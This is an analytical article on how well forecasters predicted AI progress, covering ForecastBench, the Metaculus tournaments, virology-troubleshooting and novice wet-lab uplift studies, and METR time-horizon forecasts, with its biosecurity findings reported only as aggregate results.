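The superforecasters, who know the task best, expected the earliest date, whereas in the 2022 tournament they had expected less AI progress than the experts. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes their written explanations from the full survey report. Some superforecasters thought AI would win early because of how the benchmark works. It has many questions on subjects rich in data, such as sport and finance, and the institute tests new systems every two weeks. One participant wrote that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance."

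Another superforecaster took the opposite view and expected the last bit of improvement to be "brutally hard" because it requires a system to identify when not to be confident.

Even the superforecasters' median was at or beyond the end of the trend line's confidence interval. One possible reason is that the panel forecast when AI would beat the baseline, while the trend line showed only when AI would match it. The medians don't show how much of the difference came from this and how much came from doubt that the trend would continue.

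### The institute's parity finding

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models and has another model combine them. It was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

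The test behind this claim gave Cassi's system a p-value of 0.41. If the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap this large or larger in the same direction would appear 41% of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16, so their parity with the superforecasters is less certain.

A result like this shows only that the data don't establish which side is better, which can happen when there are too few questions. In a series of contests between AI systems and professional forecasters, covered below, the professionals' lead in late 2024 was not statistically significant either, but they clearly won the next two rounds. The institute acknowledged the uncertainty and said its results were more consistent with parity than with a win for AI.

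Its trend line was off by only a few months, while Silver's forecast now looks wrong by about a decade. AI matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026, when the trend had pointed to June. An AI system first passed them on market questions at the end of June, when the trend had pointed to March. The overall finding came four months ahead of the trend's date of November.

### A baseline from 2024

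Good Judgment employs superforecasters and sells their forecasts to governments and companies, so it loses business if clients believe software is as good. The institute has a smaller interest, since its benchmark gets more attention when the result is dramatic. Both organisations have been fairly open about the facts and disagree mainly about how to interpret them.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* appeared eight days after the institute's announcement. It objects mainly that AI systems improve every month while the human score has not been updated since July 2024. The institute had already acknowledged that its comparison grows less reliable with time, and had announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment argued that another one-time comparison would also become outdated, and proposed a continuous contest with questions from real decision-makers.

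Unlike in their usual work, the superforecasters in the snapshot also worked mostly alone, under time pressure, and with little chance to revise their answers. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, each question had about eight forecasters, compared with at least 16 in the company's simplest paid work. Research has found that superforecasters do better in teams. For these reasons, a full team would probably have done better on these questions, though nobody has measured by how much.

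AI developers also had advantages that the human forecasters of 2024 lacked, because they now know which databases supply the dataset questions and can design their systems accordingly. Good Judgment adds that some market questions are also about statistics, such as whether one footballer will score more goals than another at the World Cup. The institute agrees that AI has an advantage on dataset questions, so it gave more weight to Cassi's result on market questions.

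### Are the systems only copying the market?

Good Judgment also objected that the institute had not shown whether the leading systems were making forecasts of their own or passing on market prices. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, answered part of this with an independent analysis of 423,396 market forecasts. It uses the institute's 0 to 100 index, on which a higher score is better:

| Forecast | Score on market questions |
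|---|---|
| The institute's own test models, without the market price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| The price shown to forecasters, submitted unchanged | 70.9 |
| The price on the day forecasts were due | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Cassi's system scored well above both prices, so copying alone can't explain its result, though it may have started from the price and improved on it. The superforecasters also had the price, and at least one of them wrote that it looked about right, so the same objection applies to them.

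The test models did barely better than always answering 50% when they weren't given the price, and they did worse than simply submitting the price when they were. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 were also significantly less accurate than the price they had been given.

The adjusted scores of Cassi's system and the superforecasters differ by 0.0047, about a quarter of the margin of error on either score. The superforecasters' score is −0.0173 (95% interval −0.0354 to −0.0016), and the system's is −0.0220 (−0.0403 to −0.0055). Only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions have resolved.

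The superforecaster's concern about repeated attempts applies here because, with 527 entries, a few will beat the market by luck. After Dominus corrected for this, no entry demonstrably beat the market. Dominus argues that Cassi's system and the superforecasters deserve a more lenient test because others had singled them out beforehand, and on that test both beat the market. This argument is convincing for the superforecasters, who were the baseline from the start, but less so for Cassi's system, which the institute singled out because it already led the leaderboard.

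Readers who compare old and new leaderboards can also be misled by the index itself. In April 2026 the superforecasters led on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8, and by August they trailed by 75.6 to 76.6. Their forecasts had not changed. The index adds the average difficulty of all market questions, *C*, to the adjusted score *s*, and then converts the sum:

index = 100 × (1 − √(*s* + *C*))

With *s* = −0.0173 and *C* = 0.0769, this gives 75.6. With the same *s* and April's *C* of about 0.056, it gives 80.3. The superforecasters' lead over the market had not changed, but their index fell by 4.7 points because the questions had become harder on average.

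### Contests against people forecasting now

Having people and AI systems forecast the same questions at the same time better addresses the complaint about the 2024 baseline. Metaculus does this in a regular tournament, where a team of ten Pro Forecasters, professionals with strong records, competes against a team of the best AI systems. The score below is the AI team's average per question relative to the professionals. Zero means a draw, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

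| Season | AI team's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | not significant |

Metaculus found no sign of progress over the first four seasons. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the professionals' lead almost vanished. The interval for spring is much narrower than the earlier ones, so it rules out a large lead, which the inconclusive result of late 2024 did not. Good Judgment wrote in July 2026 that the professionals had led "by a large margin" in every season, which is roughly true of 2024 and 2025 but not of 2026.

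The professionals still have an edge as individuals. In spring, nine of the ten beat every individual AI system. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that only four did so in summer, and that the AI team did much worse when it included all 274 systems instead of the best ten. Parity therefore holds only for a few specialised systems.

These contests address the objection about old data, but they cover only questions that resolve within a few months. Good Judgment says its clients mostly want forecasts on subjects where data are scarce. It points to a *Financial Times* test on American interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market and relied heavily on market prices. Before the September 2025 decision, the superforecasters correctly gave a 100% chance of a cut, while the market was in the low 90s. This is weak evidence of better judgement. On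 the log score, they gained about 0.15 bits over a forecast of 90%, and would have received an infinite penalty if the Federal Reserve had held rates.

### The Metaculus Cup

Metaculus also runs a seasonal Cup open to both humans and AI systems. In early July 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported that Metaculus users gave AI a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup, which was already under way, and a 95% chance of winning one before 2030. An AI system won the summer Cup on 5 September. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* adds that other AI systems came second and fifth.

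The users' log-score penalty is 2.7 bits, between those of the 2022 experts and superforecasters for their average AI question. Events with a 15% chance happen about one time in seven, so this is a mild miss. Luck also plays a large part in one season of about fifty questions. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose writer works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches.

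In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected from its own trend line that AI models would pass the site's ordinary crowd by April and its Pro Forecasters by mid-2027. According to Astral Codex Ten, ordinary models such as Gemini were still approaching the crowd's score in May, so the April date was slightly too early for models without specialised software around them. For models with such software, the mid-2027 date may prove too late.

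### Has AI overtaken the panel's forecast?

The panel's programming forecast was plainly overtaken. The verdict on its forecast of forecasting depends on what it takes for AI to "beat" the superforecasters:

| Standard | Met? | What it means for the medians of 2028, 2030 and 2033 |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system ranks above the 2024 baseline on market questions | Yes, June 2026 | Overtaken within about six months |
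| AI is statistically level with the 2024 baseline overall | Yes, July 2026 | Overtaken within about seven months |
| AI is demonstrably more accurate than the 2024 baseline | Not shown | Not overtaken |
| AI is demonstrably more accurate than top people forecasting now | Not shown | Not overtaken |

AI met the two looser standards, drawing level and leading on half of the benchmark, about two years before the superforecasters' median date of 2028, four years before the experts' and seven before the public's. But the panel predicted when AI would win, so it is fairer to treat the forecast as unresolved. The experts' and the public's dates look late, because AI needs only a small further gain to meet the third standard and has years to make it before those dates. The superforecasters' date could still be about right.

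AI may not make that small gain. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists who doubt that superhuman AI is near, have predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. They think that much of the remaining error comes from chance, which no forecaster can remove, and that skilled people are already close to the limit. Their view also predicts parity. If AI scores level off near the best human scores, the panel's dates may turn out to be too early, even though AI caught up faster than most of the panel seems to have expected.

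AI is also weaker on some kinds of questions that ForecastBench doesn't include. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that an earlier test by the institute found AI systems much worse at conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock-market crash. Experts consulted for the article expected AI to improve on these only gradually, and thought it still trailed the top superforecasters.

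## Forecasts of AI performance on virology troubleshooting

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters between December 2024 and February 2025, according to TIME. It asked them whether language models could help someone cause an epidemic. The median respondent expected AI to match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments only after 2030, but an OpenAI model had done so by April 2025.

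In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 78% of the experts held a doctorate and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. They estimated the risk that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, then estimated it again for thirteen scenarios in which language models had reached a specified ability. Most of them expected these abilities to arrive between 2030 and 2040.

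### What the Virology Capabilities Test measures

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics, built the Virology Capabilities Test to measure knowledge that virologists pick up from experience and colleagues. Each question describes a problem with an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that 68 virologists wrote over 500 questions from their own work, and that other experts checked them. SecureBio removed any question that a non-expert could answer by searching the web and excluded material it judged too hazardous, which left 322 questions.

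| | Score | Share of virologists outperformed |
|---|---|---|
| Individual virologists, on questions in their own fields | 22.1% | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 version | 33.6% | about 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | about 81% |
| o3 | 43.8% | 94% |

The virologists answered only questions chosen to suit their expertise, while the models' scores cover the whole test. The last column is fairer because it compares each model with each virologist on the same questions.

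The virologists scored only 22.1% on questions in their own fields. The correct answer to each question is one that several virologists agreed on, and SecureBio found that individuals were worse than expected at identifying that consensus. It suspects that models do well because their training text contains the views of many experts. Although o3 did better than nearly all the virologists, it still got more than half of the questions wrong, so it was not a reliable adviser.

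### The comparison with teams

The forecast was about teams, and a team should do better than its average member. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the full study, reports that o3 matched the best of five teams of virologists. The researchers organised this comparison after the survey because the experts had linked the threshold to a large increase in risk.

Respondents therefore had to guess both the future scores of AI systems and the score of the best team. Someone who expected the best team to get 80% would have given a late date even if their forecast of AI scores was accurate.

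The result came two to four months after the forecasts. If "after 2030" means January 2031 at the earliest, it came at least five years and eight months early. The institute's chart of these forecasts refers to AI outperforming the best team, but the institute claims only that o3 matched that team. As with ForecastBench, matching is a lower bar than outperforming, although the forecast date here was so distant that the difference hardly matters.

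### Misjudging the present and misjudging the pace

Part of the respondents' error was underestimating what AI could already do. Google released Gemini 1.5 Pro in February 2024, ten months before the survey began, and SecureBio found that it beat the median virologist. By October 2024, another model was outperforming about three-quarters of the virologists.

A forecast date depends on both the assumed starting score and the assumed rate of improvement. Suppose the best team scores 40%, and in December 2024 a forecaster believes the best model scores 10% and will gain five points a year. These numbers are invented, but the corrected values in the table are close to the real ones. Claude scored about 34%, and six months later o3 scored ten points higher.

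| Assumed score in December 2024 | Assumed gain per year | Time to reach 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 points | 6 years |
| 34% | 5 points | 1.2 years |
| 10% | 20 points | 1.5 years |
| 34% | 20 points | 4 months |

The first forecaster predicts the end of 2030. Correcting either mistake alone brings the date forward to 2026, so we can't tell from the median date how much of the error came from each. The February 2024 result suggests that some of the error probably came from misjudging what models could already do, unless respondents knew how well models compared with individual virologists and expected the teams to be far better.

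Forecasters in the earlier cases could start from a published score, such as the 6.9% on MATH in 2021, but those forecasting virology performance had none. Organisers can largely prevent respondents from misjudging current performance by testing existing models and showing them the scores before asking for dates, though they have no similar remedy for misjudging how quickly models will improve.

### What the respondents could have known

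Seth Donoughe, a SecureBio scientist and co-author of the forecasting study, was testing AI systems on virology troubleshooting at the time, and TIME reports that the respondents didn't know. SecureBio published the scores in April 2025, so the respondents could not have used them, just as most forecasters in 2022 had no access to GPT-4's unpublished MMLU score.

The survey's respondents had other evidence. OpenAI had announced o3 before the survey closed, and any virologist could have described a failed experiment to an existing chatbot and judged the reply, though few seem to have done so. SecureBio asked some of the virologists who had taken its test whether they used language models in their work, and all said no. Yet almost all expected that a model that matched their own performance would make them much more productive. These virologists were not the survey's respondents, but they came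 from a similar profession, and their answers suggest that specialists can be poorly informed about AI in their own field because they haven't tried it.

The miss doesn't establish a failure rate for the whole survey. The institute thought that models had probably reached two of the thirteen abilities, the other being answering long-form questions about biological threats. However, it chose to check the virology threshold because of the risk experts attached to it, not because the forecast already looked wrong, so the selection effect is weaker than in a list of famous misses.

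### Why the date mattered

The median expert put the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team. Over ten years at a constant rate, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 3% at the lower figure and 14% at the higher. People who expected AI to match the top team after 2030 would have thought they had years to prepare for that increase, but they had only a few months.

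The experts put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. Their estimate fell to 0.4% if the law also required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders, and AI companies protected their models against attempts to bypass the safeguards.

But the risk was not necessarily 1.5% once o3 had met the condition. Respondents who thought the threshold was more than five years away probably pictured a system far more capable than o3, at other tasks as well as this one. Respondents also rated a high test score as roughly as dangerous as half of all non-experts being able to make influenza virus. That rating is hard to defend unless a model with such a score would give a great many people practical ability. A laboratory trial soon tested a version of this assumption.

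### Forecasts of the laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran from June to August 2025. Active Site randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading language models, with biological safety filters switched off. The main measure was how many participants completed three core tasks that stand in for the work of making a virus. Five of the 76 people with only the internet succeeded, as did four of the 77 who also had language models.

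The Forecasting Research Institute had asked 77 people to predict these figures. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report the medians:

| Group | Internet only | Internet and language models | Ratio of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| 30 biosecurity experts | between the other two groups | between the other two groups | |
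| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| **Result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** | **0.8** |

Every group's median was too high in both conditions. The superforecasters came closest and the virologists were furthest off. The trial's designers had also been too optimistic, planning for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%.

Even the superforecasters' 16% was clearly too high. If that had been the true success rate with language models, a group of 77 would have produced four or fewer successes only about 0.4% of the time. The size of the models' effect is much less certain, because nine successes in total are too few to measure it. Hong and colleagues combined evidence from all five tasks in the trial and estimated that language models multiplied the chance of completing the core tasks by 1.3 (95% range 0.7 to 2.4), so the data don't rule out the doubling that superforecasters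 expected.

The virologists' two medians imply almost exactly that factor of 1.3. Their large error was mainly about what novices could do without AI, which is another case of misjudging the present. Oddly, the people who knew the work best made the largest such error, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it was to learn. The comparison is noisy, with only 17 virologists. No difference between groups was statistically significant, although the order of the three groups held in over 75% of the resampled data sets that Parry and colleagues generated.

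The same respondents estimated the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, using a slightly broader definition that included outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage. Their median was 0.3%, and three-quarters of them gave 1% or less. They made these forecasts after AI had already crossed the threshold, since Active Site approached the institute in August 2025, four months after SecureBio published its scores. If the earlier conditional forecast had correctly predicted how opinion would change, their median should have been nearer 1.5%. The comparison is imperfect because the two surveys had different respondents. TIME reported that the institute planned to question the original experts again, which would be a better check.

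After learning the trial's result, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their risk estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell to 0.2%.

### Test scores and practical effect

Forecasters underestimated AI on the virology test and overestimated it in the laboratory, so general scepticism about AI can't explain both errors. Those who forecast the laboratory results may have overcorrected after seeing how well models did on tests, but the two outcomes also measure very different things.

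*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a study in which 57 novices did biology tasks on a computer. Access to models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, made them about four times as accurate. The laboratory trial used models of the same generation but found no significant effect on its main measure.

Some of that gap arises because the chances of completing each task multiply. A person with a 40% chance of completing each of three independent tasks has only a 6% chance of completing all three, so forecasters who considered the tasks one at a time could easily have overestimated the final figure. Raising the chance on each task from 40% to 50% would nearly double the overall success rate. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that the group with language models did better on four of the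 five individual tasks, which is consistent with a small benefit that the main measure was too coarse to detect.

Hong and colleagues suggest that novices also struggle to use a model's knowledge. Experts wrote the test questions in technical language and included the relevant details. A beginner may not know which details matter or recognise a wrong answer. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because videos demonstrate manual techniques.

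The models were also wrong more often than their test scores led people to expect. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026) reviewed participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models. Many participants had failed at a planning step that required no manual skill, and the models had often given them bad advice. These findings weaken the popular explanation that the trial showed hands-on experience remains important.

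Developers still report results on the test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which uses part of a later version with 279 questions, describes it as a measure of virology knowledge, not of the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish. On that reading, the 2025 result shows that AI met the stated threshold very early, but it is much weaker evidence of a fivefold increase in risk.

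### Would newer models change the result?

No published laboratory trial of this kind has tested novices with 2026 models. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework*, from July 2026, includes no trial later than Active Site's in its comparison, and Rodriguez and colleagues still described such trials as future work in November 2026. They found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back and are better at handling badly worded questions. They therefore think a new trial could show a larger effect.

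In a post for METR (2026), Luca Righetti, a co-author of the trial, proposes running a new trial every six months. The first took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and developers released four new frontier models during it. He warns that trials may underestimate AI because participants are still learning to use it. For instance, 40% of those with language models never uploaded an image. He nevertheless concludes that the risk in 2025 was lower than most experts had inferred from test scores.

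Parry and colleagues also asked their respondents to predict the results of repeating the trial with newer models. After seeing the first result, the median respondent expected 7% of the group with language models to succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. With groups of the same size, 7% would be about five people, up from four in the first trial. Respondents had good reason to lower their forecasts, but they may have relied too heavily on one result from models that were already out of date. If the advice of 2026 models has improved as much as Rodriguez and colleagues found, AI could overtake these forecasts too.

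## Forecasts for 2026 of the length of software task AI can complete

METR's time horizon is the length of task that an AI system can complete. Unlike the percentage scores in most of the earlier cases, it has no maximum. Two sets of forecasts used it for the end of 2026, one from Ajeya Cotra, who writes the blog Planned Obsolescence and was working at METR by March 2026, and the other from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel.

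### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI systems. The version of the task set that METR adopted in January 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours.

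A task's length is normally the geometric mean of the times of the people who completed it, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. These people have about five years of relevant experience on average, but they start each task with no background on it, as a new employee would. Someone who already knew the project would usually be faster.

Each AI system attempts every task several times, and each attempt passes or fails. METR then fits a curve to the results. METR (2026), in a March post about its modelling choices, gives a formula that simplifies to

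*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half. The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β).

With *h* = 12 hours and β = 0.6, roughly the values METR's results imply for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the curve predicts:

| Length of task | Chance of success |
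|---|---|
| 1 hour 11 minutes | 80% |
| 3 hours | 70% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% |

The 80% horizon here is a tenth of the 50% horizon. Both figures measure how long the tasks take people, not how long an AI system spends working. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

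### Cotra's forecast of 24 hours

On 14 January 2026, Cotra published her forecasts for the year on Planned Obsolescence. The longest 50% horizon METR had reported by then was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. Her median forecast for the longest horizon METR would report by 31 December was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours.

She started from the long-run trend, in which the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019. Opus 4.5 came out in late November 2025, about 400 days before the end of 2026.

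- Doublings: 400 / 196 = 2.04
- Horizon at the end of 2026: 4.8 hours × 2^2.04 ≈ 20 hours

Cotra then raised the figure to 24 hours because recent growth might have been faster than the long-run trend. Two weeks later METR (2026) announced its revised task suite and doubling times for shorter periods. The table extends each trend from Opus 4.5, which scored 4 hours 49 minutes on the original tasks and 5 hours 20 minutes on the revised ones.

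| Trend since | Doubling time, original tasks | End of 2026 | Doubling time, revised tasks | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 20 hours | 196 days | 22 hours |
| 2023 | 165 days | 26 hours | 131 days | 44 hours |
| 2024 | 109 days | 61 hours | 89 days | 120 hours |

Extrapolating from trends could give anything from 20 to 120 hours, depending on the starting year and the set of tasks. Cotra's median forecast was close to the original trend since 2023.

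The faster trends gave some reason for caution. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long differ little in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through the 2-to-30-minute range after 2023, which made growth look faster. But this can't explain the growth in 2025, which was all above that range. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February of that year, had a horizon of one hour, and Opus 4.5 passed five hours nine months later, a doubling about every 113 days.

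### The March revision

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR estimated the new model's 50% horizon at about 12 hours. On 5 March, seven weeks after making her forecast, Cotra called her software forecasts "much too conservative" in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

If the horizon had grown steadily towards 24 hours, it would have reached 12 hours in mid-July, about five months after Opus 4.6 did. The record then needed only one more doubling in nearly eleven months to reach 24 hours. Even the slow trend since 2019 implied 1.7 doublings in that time, which would give 38 hours.

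Cotra didn't treat the 12-hour estimate as exact, since its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the true figure was 5.3 hours, the slow trend would give only 17 hours by the end of the year, and the January forecast would have been too high. She gave more weight to individual results. The suite had 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. AI agents had also built a web browser and a C compiler, which would each take one person weeks or months, although these projects were unusually well specified. On Planned Obsolescence, she now guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by December, if anyone could measure it.

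### How reliable is the figure of 12 hours?

METR corrected a mistake in its model on 3 March that had raised the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20%. The 12 hours is the corrected figure, but other reasonable analyses also lower it:

| Analysis of Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Counting every task under 15 minutes as a success | about 9 hours |
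| Correcting for errors in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Leaving out publicly available tasks | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Both of the last two | 5 hours 20 minutes |

Counterintuitively, improving the model's results on easy tasks lowers its time horizon, the task length at which its fitted success rate is 50%. AI systems occasionally fail at very easy tasks, and the fitted curve can only allow for this by falling slowly everywhere. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and reaches 50% at a shorter task length.

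The correction for task lengths matters because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. It thinks 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. When estimates are this noisy, the longest ones are likely to be too high, which makes the most capable systems look better than they are. The size of the correction is very uncertain, and METR could not rule out that it should be zero.

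Leaving out the public tasks lowers the figure because Opus 4.6 did exceptionally well on a few of them that involve machine-learning research. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. The drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can change the result.

Some corrections raise the estimates. METR ignores people who tried a task and failed, which can make hard tasks look shorter than they are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47% but changes the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Forecasters can therefore rely on METR's trend more than on any single model's horizon, but a forecast of the record horizon depends on a single model's value.

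### Did AI overtake the 24-hour forecast?

On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model, and gave its 50% horizon only as "at least 16 hours". METR warned the same day that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. None of those tasks was longer than 30 hours, so the data gave little indication of where the model's success rate fell below 50%. METR's June figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol don't settle the forecast either, because they were incompatible with one another and METR said they were not robust.

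The Mythos result is hard to place in Cotra's distribution because METR could state it only as a minimum of 16 hours. That figure is just above her 20th percentile. But the result also partly fits her description of her 80th percentile, a horizon "too long for METR to accurately bound in practice", which she thought would mean about 40 hours in reality.

The 80% horizon is easier to measure, and METR put it at 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview. Converting this into a 50% horizon requires an assumption about the slope of the curve. For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon was about ten times the 80% horizon in METR's standard model, and about five times in a version that gave every AI system the same slope. Those ratios would put Mythos Preview's 50% horizon at roughly 31 and 16 hours, on either side of Cotra's median. The common-slope version best predicted results that METR had held back, so the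 16-hour estimate deserves at least as much weight as the 31-hour one.

The 24-hour forecast was very probably too low, given the pace of progress and the months remaining, but the results up to May don't prove that AI had overtaken it.

In January, Cotra had noted that METR would need new tasks to measure time horizons of even 24 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's 20 November update as evidence on capabilities relevant to speeding up AI research. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but the models did worse at work that needs judgement. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, for example, its staff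 judged none of the designs useful. Time horizons from the new tasks are only loosely comparable with Cotra's forecast, as she had expected, because the mix of tasks has changed.

An AI system's time horizon could also rise sharply without a matching gain in ability, because some long tasks are made up of short ones. A test of 100 thirty-second sums takes a child 50 minutes but is no harder than a thirty-second task. METR excludes tasks that split up so easily, but Cotra argued in March that many software projects lasting months are partly like this, since several people can work on separate pieces. An AI system that can reliably do two weeks of work might therefore complete much longer projects by dividing them up. One of her colleagues proposed measuring how long a large team would take instead.

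### The expert panel's forecast of the 80% horizon

The panel's forecasts on programming problems had been far off. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel to forecast the longest 80% time horizon by the end of the year, which METR could still measure. The record was then 1.5 hours. Eighteen days after the survey opened, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview.

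| Group | Median for end of 2026 | Expected gain | Share of that gain reached by 8 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 1.9 hours | 84% |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2.0 hours | 80% |
| Public | 3.0 hours | 1.5 hours | 107% |

That day's result exceeded only the public's median forecast. The experts and superforecasters had expected slightly more than AI achieved in May, but most of the progress they expected in eight months had come within three weeks. Some participants may have answered after the result appeared, which could have raised the medians slightly.

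The forecasts were low even compared with the slow long-run trend, which METR finds is similar for the 50% and 80% horizons. That trend has a doubling time of 196 days, so a horizon of 1.5 hours in April would grow to 3.7 hours by the end of December. With a doubling time of 131 days, it would reach 5.8 hours.

The panel also forecast when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours. The medians were 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. If the horizon doubles every 196 days from Mythos Preview's 3.1 hours, it will reach eight hours around the end of January 2027. The experts' two medians imply a severe slowdown after 2026, with the horizon doubling about once every three years.

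The accuracy of these forecasts also depends on METR's modelling choices. Other reasonable curves up to double the 80% horizons of recent models, so a change of method could move the record by as much as Mythos Preview did. If METR keeps its method, the experts' and superforecasters' forecasts for 2026 look likely to be too low.

### Test tasks and real work

METR's original tasks have clear instructions and answers that a program can check. Most jobs don't, and METR warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do a professional's eight-hour workday.

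OpenAI's figures for its own research work show a large gap. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, agents completed these shares of tasks without human intervention:

| Length of task for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

METR's curve for Opus 4.6 predicts about 70% success on a three-hour task, though the comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data of this kind to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research. He also finds that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks grew much more slowly from June to October than those forecasts predicted.

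This is a good objection to using time horizons to predict the automation of research. It doesn't make the forecasts above more accurate, because Cotra and the panel were predicting METR's measurements. OpenAI's agents also improved quickly, nearly tripling their success rate on the longer tasks in seven months.

### Cotra's ten other forecasts

In January Cotra had also named two tasks in each of five categories. She gave AI about an 80% chance of doing the easier one by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of doing the harder one. On Planned Obsolescence she scored all ten as of 13 August, with help from two AI models:

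| Category | Easier task | Status | Harder task | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Done "in spirit" |
| Game play | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Game design | Make a crude two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent long text game or visual novel | Not done |
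| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a ten-minute film of festival standard | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |

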